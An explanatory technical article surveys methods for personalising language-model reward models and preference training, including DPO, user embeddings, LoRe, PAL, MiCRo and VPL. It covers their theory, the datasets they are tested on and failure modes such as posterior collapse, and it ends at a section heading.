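# Personalising language models to individual users: the competing methods and how they compare with reward models

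## What it means to personalise a language model

Personalising a language model means making its replies depend on who is asking as well as on the question. For example, if two people ask how a mortgage works, one may want a two-sentence answer and the other may want the arithmetic. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalised model as one that conditions its reply on the query and on data about the user, such as a profile, past conversations, earlier writing or ratings. Much of the research uses less information than this, only a record of which of two replies a person preferred. Developers already use such records to train the models that all users share, and most personalisation methods modify that training.

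### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to the same prompt and a person picks one. The prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply make up a preference pair.

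A second network, the reward model, turns these picks into numbers. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and outputs a single score, r(x, y). The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for rating sports teams. It makes the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

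Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded picks are as probable as possible under this formula. In practice that means minimising, over all pairs, the loss ln(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one. Some values give a feel for it:

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the recorded pick | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
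| 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −0.405 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Confident mistakes cost far more than confident successes save. Also, adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference enters.

The policy is the language model that writes the replies. In the last stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its replies score well, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model it started as. The quantity to maximise is

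average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, reference)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy would drift towards replies unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little, and it might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

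π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The policy scales the reference model's probability for each reply up or down according to the reply's score. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Finding Z(x) means summing over every possible reply, which takes too much computation, so developers use reinforcement learning instead.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this. Solving the formula for the score gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both replies in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

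−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs with this loss, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy's implied scores have the pair in the wrong order. About people, DPO assumes exactly what the reward model assumes: a single scoring function lies behind everybody's picks.

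### Why pooling fails

Ordinary training puts all the pairs together and ignores who made each choice. The result is a global reward model. Suppose 100 people compare the same two replies, and 60 prefer A, a direct answer, while 40 prefer B, which carries more caveats. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the same split to argue that a pooled model ends up optimising for directness. The arithmetic bears this out. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss is

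0.6 · ln(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.4 · ln(1 + exp(d))

and it is smallest where the Bradley–Terry probability equals 0.6, at d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The average loss there is 0.673, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that scores the two replies equally. Widening the gap makes things worse: at d = 2 the average climbs to 0.93, because the 40 dissenting picks become so expensive. So training settles on 0.405. The model then ranks A first for everyone, and is right about all of the majority and none of the minority. Another thousand people with the same split would leave the answer where it is.

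Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. A reward model that can assign any scores reproduces the share of people who voted each way on each pair, so it ranks the pair by majority vote. (Real datasets rarely hold 100 votes on one pair, so a real network pools votes across similar pairs.) They also show that the minority always gets the worse estimate. In the example, the pooled probability of preferring A is 0.6. The true probability is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, so the errors are 0.4 and 0.6. With a 90/10 split, the errors become 0.1 and 0.9.

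The policy can make the imbalance much larger. If the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, the best policy writes them in the ratio exp(0.405/β) to 1. At β = 1 that is 1.5 to 1, the same as the vote. At β = 0.1 it is about 58 to 1, so the policy rarely writes the response that 40% of users prefer. Li and colleagues found that plain DPO also favoured the majority in a controlled test. They took ten annotators' recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts and changed them so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The DPO-trained model wrote longer summaries than the model it started from.

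Mixing the replies doesn't solve this. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 51/49 split. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while sampling answers in proportion to their popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. In the 60/40 case, sampling pleases a random user 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is worse than the 60% from always writing A. Choosing the reply based on which user is asking would please 100% of users.

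That last figure depends on an assumption, though. If all 100 people are instead undecided, and each would pick A six times out of ten, the pooled data look the same and the score difference is again 0.405. This time it is correct for every one of them, so personalisation has nothing to add. Poddar, Wan and colleagues point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) that the Bradley–Terry model can account for this kind of noise but not for people who want different things. Only repeated choices by the same person can distinguish the two cases.

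A shared model is the better choice where people agree. Barreto and colleagues show that a model able to tell users apart may then need more examples to reach the same accuracy, because it has more to learn and the distinctions don't help. Li and colleagues suggest that a common standard is reasonable for factuality and safety but not for style. The accuracy lost by pooling people's preferences therefore varies a great deal from user to user. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one set of eight simulated users, the majority vote matched one user's choices 93% of the time and another's only 33%.

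### A reward model that knows the user

The most direct repair is to give the reward model a third input. A user-embedding reward model computes r(x, y, e_u), where e_u is a list of numbers (a vector, or embedding) that stands for user u. The Bradley–Terry formula stays as it was, but now applies to one person at a time:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A, e_u) − r(x, B, e_u) )

Training learns the numbers in e_u together with the shared network, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. A pair from user u updates the shared network and that user's vector, but not other users' vectors. In the 60/40 example, one number per user would be enough. Suppose training sets it to +1 for people who like A and −1 for those who like B, and the network learns to make the score difference (A minus B) equal to 2 · e_u. Each person's actual choice then gets a probability of 0.88, and the average loss drops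 from 0.67 to 0.13. The vector has to interact with the reply, because a bonus that depended only on the user would be added to both scores and cancel out.

Dong and colleagues test a version whose loss has two parts. The first, weighted by α, scores each pair with the user's own vector. The second, weighted by 1 − α, scores the same pair with a generic vector, e_0, which comes to represent what users have in common.

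Personalising a model this way requires data in which every pair is labelled with the person who made the choice. Barreto and colleagues consider this a small demand, since an anonymous number is enough and whoever collects the data already has it. Getting enough pairs from each person is harder. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that individual users often interact too little for a system to learn much from them. According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a separate model for each user overfits the few comparisons available, while a single shared model misses individual preferences.

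Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss across the whole population of users. Part of the bound comes from variation within each user's data and shrinks as each rater supplies more pairs. Another part comes from differences between users and shrinks only with more raters, roughly as one over the square root of their number. For a fixed number of pairs, the bound is lowest with as many raters as possible and one pair from each. But a single choice gives almost no information about what a user's learned vector should be, so anyone collecting data for this model has to compromise between many people and many choices per person.

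A choice shows which reply a person preferred but not by how much. Poddar and colleagues warn that the learned scores may therefore span a narrow range for one user and a very wide one for another. This difference in range may not make predictions of users' choices less accurate, but it can harm the training of one policy on all the scores at once.

### New users, and text instead of scores

The plain user-embedding model has vectors only for seen users, meaning people whose choices were in the training data. For an unseen user, it can use e_0, but then its answer is close to the global reward model's. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes the same limit in PAL, a method that stores a set of learned weights under each user's label.

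Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe the harder test in *LoRe*. Users who contributed nothing to training supply a few preference pairs afterwards, and the system has to infer their preferences from these. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) simulates this by splitting each person's pairs into two sets, one for inferring the preference and the other for computing the personalised reward. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen reply higher.

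A system can add a new user by freezing the network and fitting a new vector to that user's few preference pairs. But if the vector has hundreds of entries and the user has made only five choices, many vectors will fit those choices perfectly and give different predictions for the sixth. How well five choices predict the next one depends on how many ways the model allows users to differ.

The other gap is that a reward model produces scores, not text. A developer can use the scores to produce text by generating several replies and keeping the best, by training a policy against the scores, or by adding the scores to the policy's token probabilities as it writes, which is called reward-guided decoding. None of these is sure to preserve the reward model's advantage. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) compared ranking accuracy with policy accuracy, the share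 of pairs ranked correctly by the scoring rule that steers generation. The two measures put the methods in only loosely similar orders. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31. Methods 20 points apart in ranking accuracy had nearly the same policy accuracy.

Generated text is also hard to evaluate. A held-out pair records which reply the person preferred, but, as Bose and colleagues observe, researchers cannot ask the people in an old dataset what they think of a newly written reply. Researchers mostly use another language model as the judge, often one trained on pooled preferences.

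Xie and colleagues define the goal as finding, for each user u, the policy whose replies have the highest expected reward r(x, y, u). Nobody can observe this reward function, so a method has to learn from many users' choices, adapt to a new user from a few of that user's own choices, and then write text that user prefers. A method that learns well from many users' choices may still adapt poorly to a new user or fail to write text they prefer.

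Researchers personalising a language model start with an assumption about how people differ. That assumption determines what a few choices can reveal about a user, and so which method to use. They then compare the method with the global and user-embedding reward models on the same users and the same pairs. They also need to check for harm, because better predictions can hide it. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to individual users, its results on safety and reasoning tests fell by as much as 20%.

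## Choose an assumption about how users differ

A personalised reward model needs an assumption about what can vary between users. The table lists seven, most of them with a method that follows from the assumption. LoRe, PReF and PAL combine a few shared parts in proportions that differ by user. VPL (variational preference learning, by Poddar and colleagues) infers a hidden variable from a user's choices. MPU trains a small separate scoring network for each user. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains one reward model for each of several hidden groups.

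| Assumption | Score for user u | Shared between users | What a new user supplies | Data that would contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One taste plus noise (global reward model) | r(x, y) | Everything | Nothing | The same people keep siding with the minority |
| A few groups (MiCRo) | r_k(x, y), where k is the user's group | K reward models | Enough choices to find the group | Members of one group disagree in predictable ways |
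| Points in a low-dimensional space (LoRe, PReF, PAL) | w_u · R(x, y), where R is a short list of scores | The functions that compute R | Enough choices to fit a few weights | Some users' choices fit no setting of the weights |
| A hidden variable (VPL) | r(x, y, z), with z inferred from u's choices | The scoring network and the network that infers z | A few labelled pairs | Two samples of one user's choices lead to conflicting predictions |
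| Unrelated individuals (MPU) | r_u(x, y) | Nothing about taste | Enough choices to train a model | Other people's choices improve the predictions for u |
| Known dimensions, chosen weights | w_u · R(x, y), with R and w_u both known | Scoring functions for named qualities | The weights | The user's choices go against the stated weights |
| Tastes that fit into words | r(x, y, t_u), where t_u is a text | A model that reads t_u | A description, or a history to write one from | Numbers fitted to past choices predict better than any description |

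The dot in w_u · R(x, y) means multiplying each shared score by the user's weight for it and adding up the results. (PAL uses a distance instead in one of its versions.)

### From one taste to unrelated individuals

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated choices by the same person to measure how much people differ. If p is the pooled share of picks for A, and J is the chance that one random person would pick A on two separate occasions, then J − p² is the variance, across people, of the probability of picking A. In the earlier 60/40 vote, if each of the 100 people picks A 60% of the time, J is 0.36 and the variance is zero. If 60 of them always pick A and 40 never do, J is 0.6 and the variance is 0.24. A model trained on pairs of answers from the same person to different questions can estimate J, so nobody has to answer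 the same question twice.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a spread of scores instead of one number. This is a small step from assuming that all users share one taste. The spread shows that people disagree about a reply, but it can't predict what a particular user will choose, as Poddar and colleagues point out.

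With groups, it matters what belongs to a group. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, put each user in exactly one of K clusters. Shen and colleagues attach the group to the preference pair instead:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over k of P(group k | x) · σ( r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B) )

The mix of groups depends on the prompt x, so the same person can side with one group on code and another on stories. This version doesn't need a record of who made which choice, whereas Park and colleagues' version needs enough choices from each new user to identify their cluster. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, so telling four clusters apart takes at least two choices, and more if the choices are noisy. Somebody also has to set K, the number of groups. Shen and colleagues found that too few groups hurt accuracy,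 while surplus groups mostly ended up with low weights. If accuracy on held-out choices keeps rising until there is nearly one group per user, groups are the wrong way to describe how users differ.

The low-dimensional assumption comes from recommender systems. Bose and colleagues start from a table of scores with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty. If the full table is the product of a narrow matrix of user weights and a short matrix of shared scores (P = WR), then a few entries in a row are enough to fill in the rest. A language model can write far too many replies for each to have a column, so LoRe replaces the shared matrix with a function R(x, y) that computes B scores for any reply.

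In LoRe, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so if every reward function scores reply A above reply B, the model can't represent a user who prefers B. To serve users who want the opposite of what one function rewards, training has to produce another function that rewards what they want.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever reply lies closer to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* traces this idea to political science and psychometrics. PAL makes each ideal point a weighted average of K shared prototypes, again with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and learns the space in which to measure distance. A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces distance with an inner product. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.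 Adding a user requires learning only that user's weights, but more prototypes mean more weights to learn, so each new user has to make more comparisons.

Treating users as unrelated places no restrictions on how they differ, but the number of parameters grows quickly as users are added. Suppose a frozen language model turns each reply into 4,096 numbers, as in LoRe's experiments, and there are 643 users. A separate linear reward for each user needs about 2.6 million parameters (643 × 4,096), while eight shared linear functions plus eight weights per user need about 38,000. If each user supplies four pairs, there are fewer than 2,600 pairs to fit either model. Separate models make sense when each user has made a great many choices, or when other users' choices don't help predict theirs.

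Under the last two assumptions in the table, users can say what they want. With known dimensions, a developer has scoring functions for qualities such as brevity or harmlessness, and the user sets the weights. This requires no preference pairs. Bose and colleagues object that people find their tastes hard to put into words and may not know what weights they want.

A written description of a user's preferences can include conditions that a fixed list of weights can't, such as "short answers at work, long ones when I'm studying". In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues train a language model to infer a persona for the current situation and write a scoring rubric from it. The method also draws on the preferences of similar users. The abstract criticises earlier personalised reward models for reducing preferences that vary with the situation to a small, fixed set of principles. This criticism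 only partly applies to LoRe, because its shared functions take the prompt as input and can score brevity differently for different questions, although the user's weights on those functions stay the same.

### Three ways to describe a user by numbers

Like the user-embedding reward model, VPL and LoRe describe a user by a list of numbers. They differ from that model in where the numbers come from and what the numbers can affect.

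In the user-embedding model, the network can combine the user's vector with the reply in any way. LoRe also fits numbers to the user's own pairs, but it fits only B numbers per user and uses them only as weights in a sum. With B = 5 and weights that add up to 1, a new user has four free numbers. With B = 1, a new user has none, and LoRe becomes a global reward model.

VPL restricts how the numbers are produced but lets the network use them in any way. A second network, the encoder, maps a set of the user's labelled pairs to a probability distribution over the hidden variable z. Training adds a KL divergence penalty for moving this distribution away from a standard one shared by all users. A new user's z comes from running the encoder once, with no fitting. Two people who give the same answers to the same questions get the same distribution. VPL assumes that the encoder was trained on enough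 similar people to infer what those answers imply.

### What the theory establishes

Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when users form groups. They assume K groups, each with a share of at least ρ on every prompt. The expected loss on a pair then splits into two parts. One part is the noise in each group's own choices, which would remain even with a perfect model for every group. The other is the KL divergence between each group's true probability of picking A and the single probability that the model gives to everyone. This divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The squared differences, added up over the groups, are smallest when the model predicts the plain average of the groups' probabilities, and there they come to K times the variance. So, averaged over prompts and pairs,

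loss ≥ noise within groups + 2ρK · (variance of the groups' probabilities)

The argument works with the variance of the groups' probabilities, but the theorem as printed uses the variance of their score differences instead. The printed version can't be right in general, because score differences have no upper limit, while a model that scores all replies equally has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the groups want.

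For example, suppose 60% of users pick A nine times out of ten and the other 40% pick it one time in ten. The noise within groups is 0.33. The second term is 2 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.16, or about 0.26, so no single model can get its loss below 0.59. The best single model predicts a 58% chance of A for every user and has a loss of 0.68.

The comparison here is with a model that is given the group behind each choice. For a system without that information, 0.58 is the best possible prediction on this pair. With three or more replies, though, a single Bradley–Terry model can fail to match even the pooled votes. Suppose half the users score replies A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half score all three equally. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. A single model that matches those two figures must predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure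 is 74%. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of such models. A mismatch like this in real data suggests that users differ, though it could also mean that individual users don't follow the Bradley–Terry rule.

How much data does personalisation need? Park and colleagues answer this for rewards of the low-dimensional kind, where each user has k numbers that combine k shared features of a reply. They bound the gap, in the user's own expected reward, between the policy they learn and the best one. If N users each supply n choices, the bound is, leaving out constants and a small extra term, the square root of

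k · (complexity of the shared features) / (N · n) + (k + log N) / n

Everybody's choices help to learn the shared features, but the user's own numbers are learned only from that user's n choices, so recruiting more people can't make up for having little data on this user. For a new user the bound has the same form, with a constant in place of log N. Park and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can get the gap below the order of √(k/n), so quadrupling a user's choices halves this lower limit.

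These guarantees hold only if every user's reward can be expressed in the shared features and the training users are diverse enough to cover all k dimensions. If nobody in the training data cared about humour, the features may not capture it, and a new user who does care gets no guarantee. For clusters, Park and colleagues find that using more of them fits people better but leaves less data for each, and that the guarantee improves more slowly as data accumulates.

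A developer who wants a single policy for everyone needs a rule for combining people's rewards. Park and colleagues give guarantees for a family of rules that runs from the lowest reward any user gets, through the average, to the highest. Shirali and colleagues argue that only a weighted average (plus a constant) is safe, because a developer can't tell from people's choices where each person's scale starts. If Ann scores two replies at 2 and 0, and Bob scores them at 1 and 3, the lowest-reward rule picks the first reply, 1 to 0. Adding 10 to both of Ann's scores doesn't change her predicted choices, but the rule now picks the second reply, 3 to 1. I think this objection is decisive wherever choices are the only data. A developer needs further reason to believe that scores are comparable between people before using the other rules.

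Ordinary training doesn't maximise the average reward either. Shirali and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, DPO ranks replies by Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers the reply to a random alternative from the dataset. Their example has three equally common types of reader. One scores short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, another at 4, 1 and 0, and the last at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others, so DPO ranks them first, although no type strongly wants them. Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Across 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, changing how often each option came up as an alternative could reorder the options in 306 and change the winner in 136.

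Collecting more anonymous choices doesn't reveal which response has the higher average reward. If everyone prefers A by 0.405 reward points, A gets 60% of the votes and has the higher average. If three-quarters of people prefer A by 1.39 points and the rest prefer B by 8, A still gets 60% of the votes, but B has the higher average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking by average reward without some information about who made the choices. Two choices known to come from the same person are enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

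Even when every type of user labels every pair, training one policy directly on those labels may mean discarding most of them. Shirali and colleagues construct a DPO-style loss that finds the right policy from such data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, every loss of this kind that finds the right policy has to discard the disagreements. For example, if two types pick A 90% of the time and two pick it 10% of the time, all four agree only 1.6% of the time. In practice, they recommend training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabelling the data with the result. A developer who wants one policy for everybody may therefore still need personalised reward models to train it.

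### What each dataset assumes

Simulated users differ in whatever way their designer chose, so a method can do well on them just because it makes the same assumption.

The clearest case is UltraFeedback-P, which Poddar and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each reply has separate scores for four qualities. Each simulated user always picks the reply that scores higher on one particular quality. One version has two users, one who cares about helpfulness and one who cares about honesty, and the other has four. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agree or are indifferent. In the two-user version, the users disagree on every remaining pair, so a global reward model can't exceed about 50% accuracy if both label the pairs equally often. The dataset is a good test of whether a method can tell a few sharply different groups apart, but it can't show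 how much personalisation would gain among people who mostly agree.

PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight replies each, and ten existing reward models score every reply. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for a reply is the weighted sum of the ten scores. LoRe uses the same formula. Bose and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. They use values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and call the last "near uniform". That name is misleading if α applies to each weight separately, as is usual. The sum of a user's squared weights is 1 if a single reward model decides everything and 0.1 if all ten count equally. Its expected value is 0.99, 0.92 and 0.55 at the three settings, so even the "near uniform" users typically put most of their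 weight on one or two reward models. At the two lower settings, the users nearly form ten groups, one for each reward model. Each preference pair also compares a user's highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one, which leaves out closer comparisons.

PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 real people from 75 countries, who judged replies in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Nobody decided in advance how these people should differ, but each of them supplied little data. Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and split the rest into 643 seen and 643 unseen users. After they set aside half of each person's data for testing, fewer than four pairs per user remained on average. That is too few to check any assumption about one individual, and it gives an obvious advantage to methods that pool information across users.

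Studies that use Reddit TL;DR, a collection of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, define users either as the real annotators or by a style preference. Chen and colleagues and Bose and colleagues use the real annotators' choices, which carry an identifier for each annotator. Bose and colleagues keep the 40 annotators with at least 50 choices each, and treat 20 as seen users and 20 as unseen. These annotators labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average. Li and colleagues also trained on the real choices, but their summary-length test used altered labels and defined users by a style preference.

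The real annotators may be unusually alike. Chen and colleagues note that they followed a strict rubric, and that the project kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers' own answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, going from one prototype to five raised accuracy for seen users only from 59.3% to 59.7%. But Bose and colleagues measured a gain of three to six points for LoRe over a global reward model on their 40 annotators, so some differences seem to remain despite the selection. When labels are altered, the experimenter sets the amount of disagreement, so a gain on altered labels can't be compared with a gain on the real choices.

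## Infer a hidden user variable from a few answers

VPL's encoder, the network that infers z from a few labelled pairs, runs only once for each new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that this step takes 0.2 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit each user's parameters by gradient descent. These times exclude the time a language model needs to process the user's pairs.

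### From labelled pairs to a score

The reward model that Poddar and colleagues built for text works as follows.

1. A frozen language model processes a prompt and a reply together and turns them into a vector, its internal state at the last token. This model never changes, so a developer can compute the vectors once and store them.
2. For each of the user's pairs, a small network combines the vector of the chosen reply with that of the rejected one. The order of the two tells the network which reply the user chose.
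3. A self-attention layer combines the results from all the pairs into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of the hidden variable z. Together these define a Gaussian distribution over z. There are 512 coordinates with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama 2 7B.
4. The system draws z from this distribution.
5. Another network, the scorer, takes the vector of a new reply joined to z and outputs r(s, z), where s stands for the prompt and reply together.

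Training changes the language model behind the scorer through small add-on matrices. The random draw in step 4 is unnecessary at test time. The re-implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero, so the same answers always lead to the same scores.

With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues had to repeat each training pair four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other answers. This probably helps because the encoder has to produce a useful z from whichever questions a person answered.

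### The training objective

Training maximises

average of ln P(recorded choice | z) − β · KL( q(z | the user's labelled pairs), p(z) )

Here q is the encoder's distribution, known as the posterior, and p is the prior, the distribution of z before the user has answered anything. The prior normally has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate.

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, with r(s, z) as the score. It is high when z makes the user's choices probable. The second term penalises moving the posterior away from the prior. A coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and 0.82 when the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. This discourages the encoder from moving the posterior far from the prior when the evidence is weak, and it keeps all users' values of z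 in the same region.

The weight β can determine whether the model gains anything by using z. Suppose there are two equally common types of user who disagree about every pair. Without z, the best possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per choice. Knowing the user's type would reduce it to zero. But if z identifies the type, it holds ln 2 of information about it, so the average divergence is at least ln 2. If β is 1 and each z is used to predict only one further choice, the divergence penalty cancels the reduction in loss, and the model gains nothing by using z.

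In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues used a far smaller β, setting it to 0.0001 on a toy dataset about pets and to 0 on UltraFeedback-P. Setting β to 0 removes the second term, so their UltraFeedback-P results are evidence for the encoder and the scorer but not for the penalty.

### Turning the scores into a policy

A user's choices don't determine how widely their scores are spread. For someone who always picks A over B, score differences of 5 and 50 both make that choice almost certain. Training might therefore give replies A, B and C scores of 5, 0 and −5 for one user, and −50, 0 and 50 for another with the reverse tastes. A policy trained on both sets of scores would gain ten times as much reward from pleasing the second user.

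VPL's remedy is to replace each score with the average probability of winning a comparison:

r̃(s, z) = average over s′ of σ( r(s, z) − r(s′, z) )

where s′ runs over a sample of alternatives. If the alternatives are A, B and C themselves, the first user's scores become 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, and the second user's become 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. For any one user the order stays the same, because r̃ rises whenever r does. The spacing, however, depends on the alternatives. If most of them are bad, every decent reply scores close to 1 and the policy has little reason to prefer the best.

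Poddar and colleagues tried other ways of rescaling each user's scores on a maze task. Dividing by the user's average ruined the policy, and using the probabilities gave the highest success rate. On a robot-arm task, dividing by the maximum score worked about as well as using the probabilities.

The policy is trained on recorded behaviour without rewards. Each recording is given a z drawn from the prior, and every step in it is labelled with r̃ for that z. Reinforcement learning then trains a single policy that takes z as an input. When a new user answers some questions, the encoder turns the answers into z, and the policy acts on it. This works only if real users' values of z resemble those drawn from the prior during training, so a developer who sets β to zero needs to check this.

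Poddar and colleagues tested the policies only on simulated control tasks. A point moved through a maze to the user's preferred goal, a robot arm put a box in one of two places, and a household robot put away a bowl or sorted kitchen objects by material or function. In the maze, the policy trained with a shared reward model converged on a wrong goal, while the one trained with VPL did about as well as a policy that knew the user's true goal. VPL also beat the shared model with 100 simulated users who ranked five places for the bowl. For language, the researchers trained only the reward model, so the 2024 work contains no text generated by a VPL policy.

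### Choosing the questions

If everybody prefers cats to rabbits, asking a user to choose between them reveals nothing about that user. Because the encoder outputs a distribution over z, VPL can estimate how much a set of questions would reveal before asking them. It draws many candidate sets, runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each (256 patterns for eight questions), and keeps the set whose answers carry the most information about z.

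In the control tasks, questions chosen in this way matched the performance of random ones with half as many. (An appendix gives a larger saving, about two chosen questions against about eight random ones.)

One weakness of the calculation is that it treats all patterns of answers as equally likely. If everyone in the training data answers a question the same way, the answer nobody gave could still lead the encoder to an unusual z and make the question look informative. The method also selects questions only once, after training, so every new user gets the same questionnaire whatever they answer first.

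### The results from 2024

With GPT-2, VPL predicted 74.75% of choices correctly on the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, compared with 49.84% for the shared reward model. On the four-user version, it predicted 61.49% correctly, versus 53.48% for the shared model. A single run with Llama 2 7B on the two-user version gave 76.41% for VPL and 47.17% for the shared model.

These gains would be smaller in ordinary use, because UltraFeedback-P leaves out the pairs on which all users agree. The two-user version keeps about 4,000 pairs per user from a dataset of 64,000. A gain of 25 points on a sixteenth of the pairs comes to about 1.6 points overall, if nothing changes on the rest.

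The pets dataset shows the same effect. Two simulated users both like birds best and rabbits least, and disagree only about cats and dogs. The shared model scored 94.92% across all comparisons but 63.27% on those between cats and dogs. VPL scored 100% on both.

VPL still worked well when some answers were careless. When Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of the answers that the encoder received at test time, VPL still beat the shared model, and longer questionnaires made it more robust. When they flipped half, which leaves no information about the user, its accuracy fell to that of the shared model.

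### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL with newer Llama 3 models and found that it often behaved like a global reward model. The encoder gave every user the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scores no longer depended on z. This failure, called posterior collapse, also occurs in other models with hidden variables.

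Swapping the chosen and rejected replies in all of a user's labelled pairs reveals whether the posterior has collapsed. A user who always picked the shorter reply now always picks the longer one, so the posterior should change. In a collapsed model, it stays the same. Kim and Kim found that in a healthy model the mean changes sign while the variance stays the same, which makes sense because the reversed user has the opposite preferences but is just as consistent.

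They suggest two causes. First, people's choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so z is not very informative early in training. Second, the scorer can predict many choices from the full prompt and reply alone.

The size of the penalty on information in z can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and Kim's VPL runs collapsed even with β at 0.0000003, where telling two types of user apart adds almost no penalty. More likely, the scorer makes progress without z, so the first term of the objective gives the encoder hardly any useful signal. The penalty is then the only steady influence on the encoder, and even a tiny penalty will eventually pull it to the prior. Their training curves fit this account, since the encoder's outputs carried some signal at first and then drifted towards mean 0 and variance 1.

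Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, found the same failure when each user's data stays on their own device. They attribute it to the small amount of data on each device, which lets the penalty outweigh the first term. In their tests, plain VPL's results fell by seven to nine points on unseen users. To address the failure, they replace the standard prior with a weighted mixture of other users' posteriors. They also cap the variance, so that the encoder can't match the prior just by becoming more uncertain. During training, they randomly switch off the part of the prediction that doesn't use z, which forces the model to rely on z.

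As printed, though, their formula for choosing between the first reply and the second adds an amount that depends only on z. That can favour whichever reply comes first but not whichever is more helpful, so it's unclear how much of their gains comes from better knowledge of the user.

### Swap-guided Preference Learning

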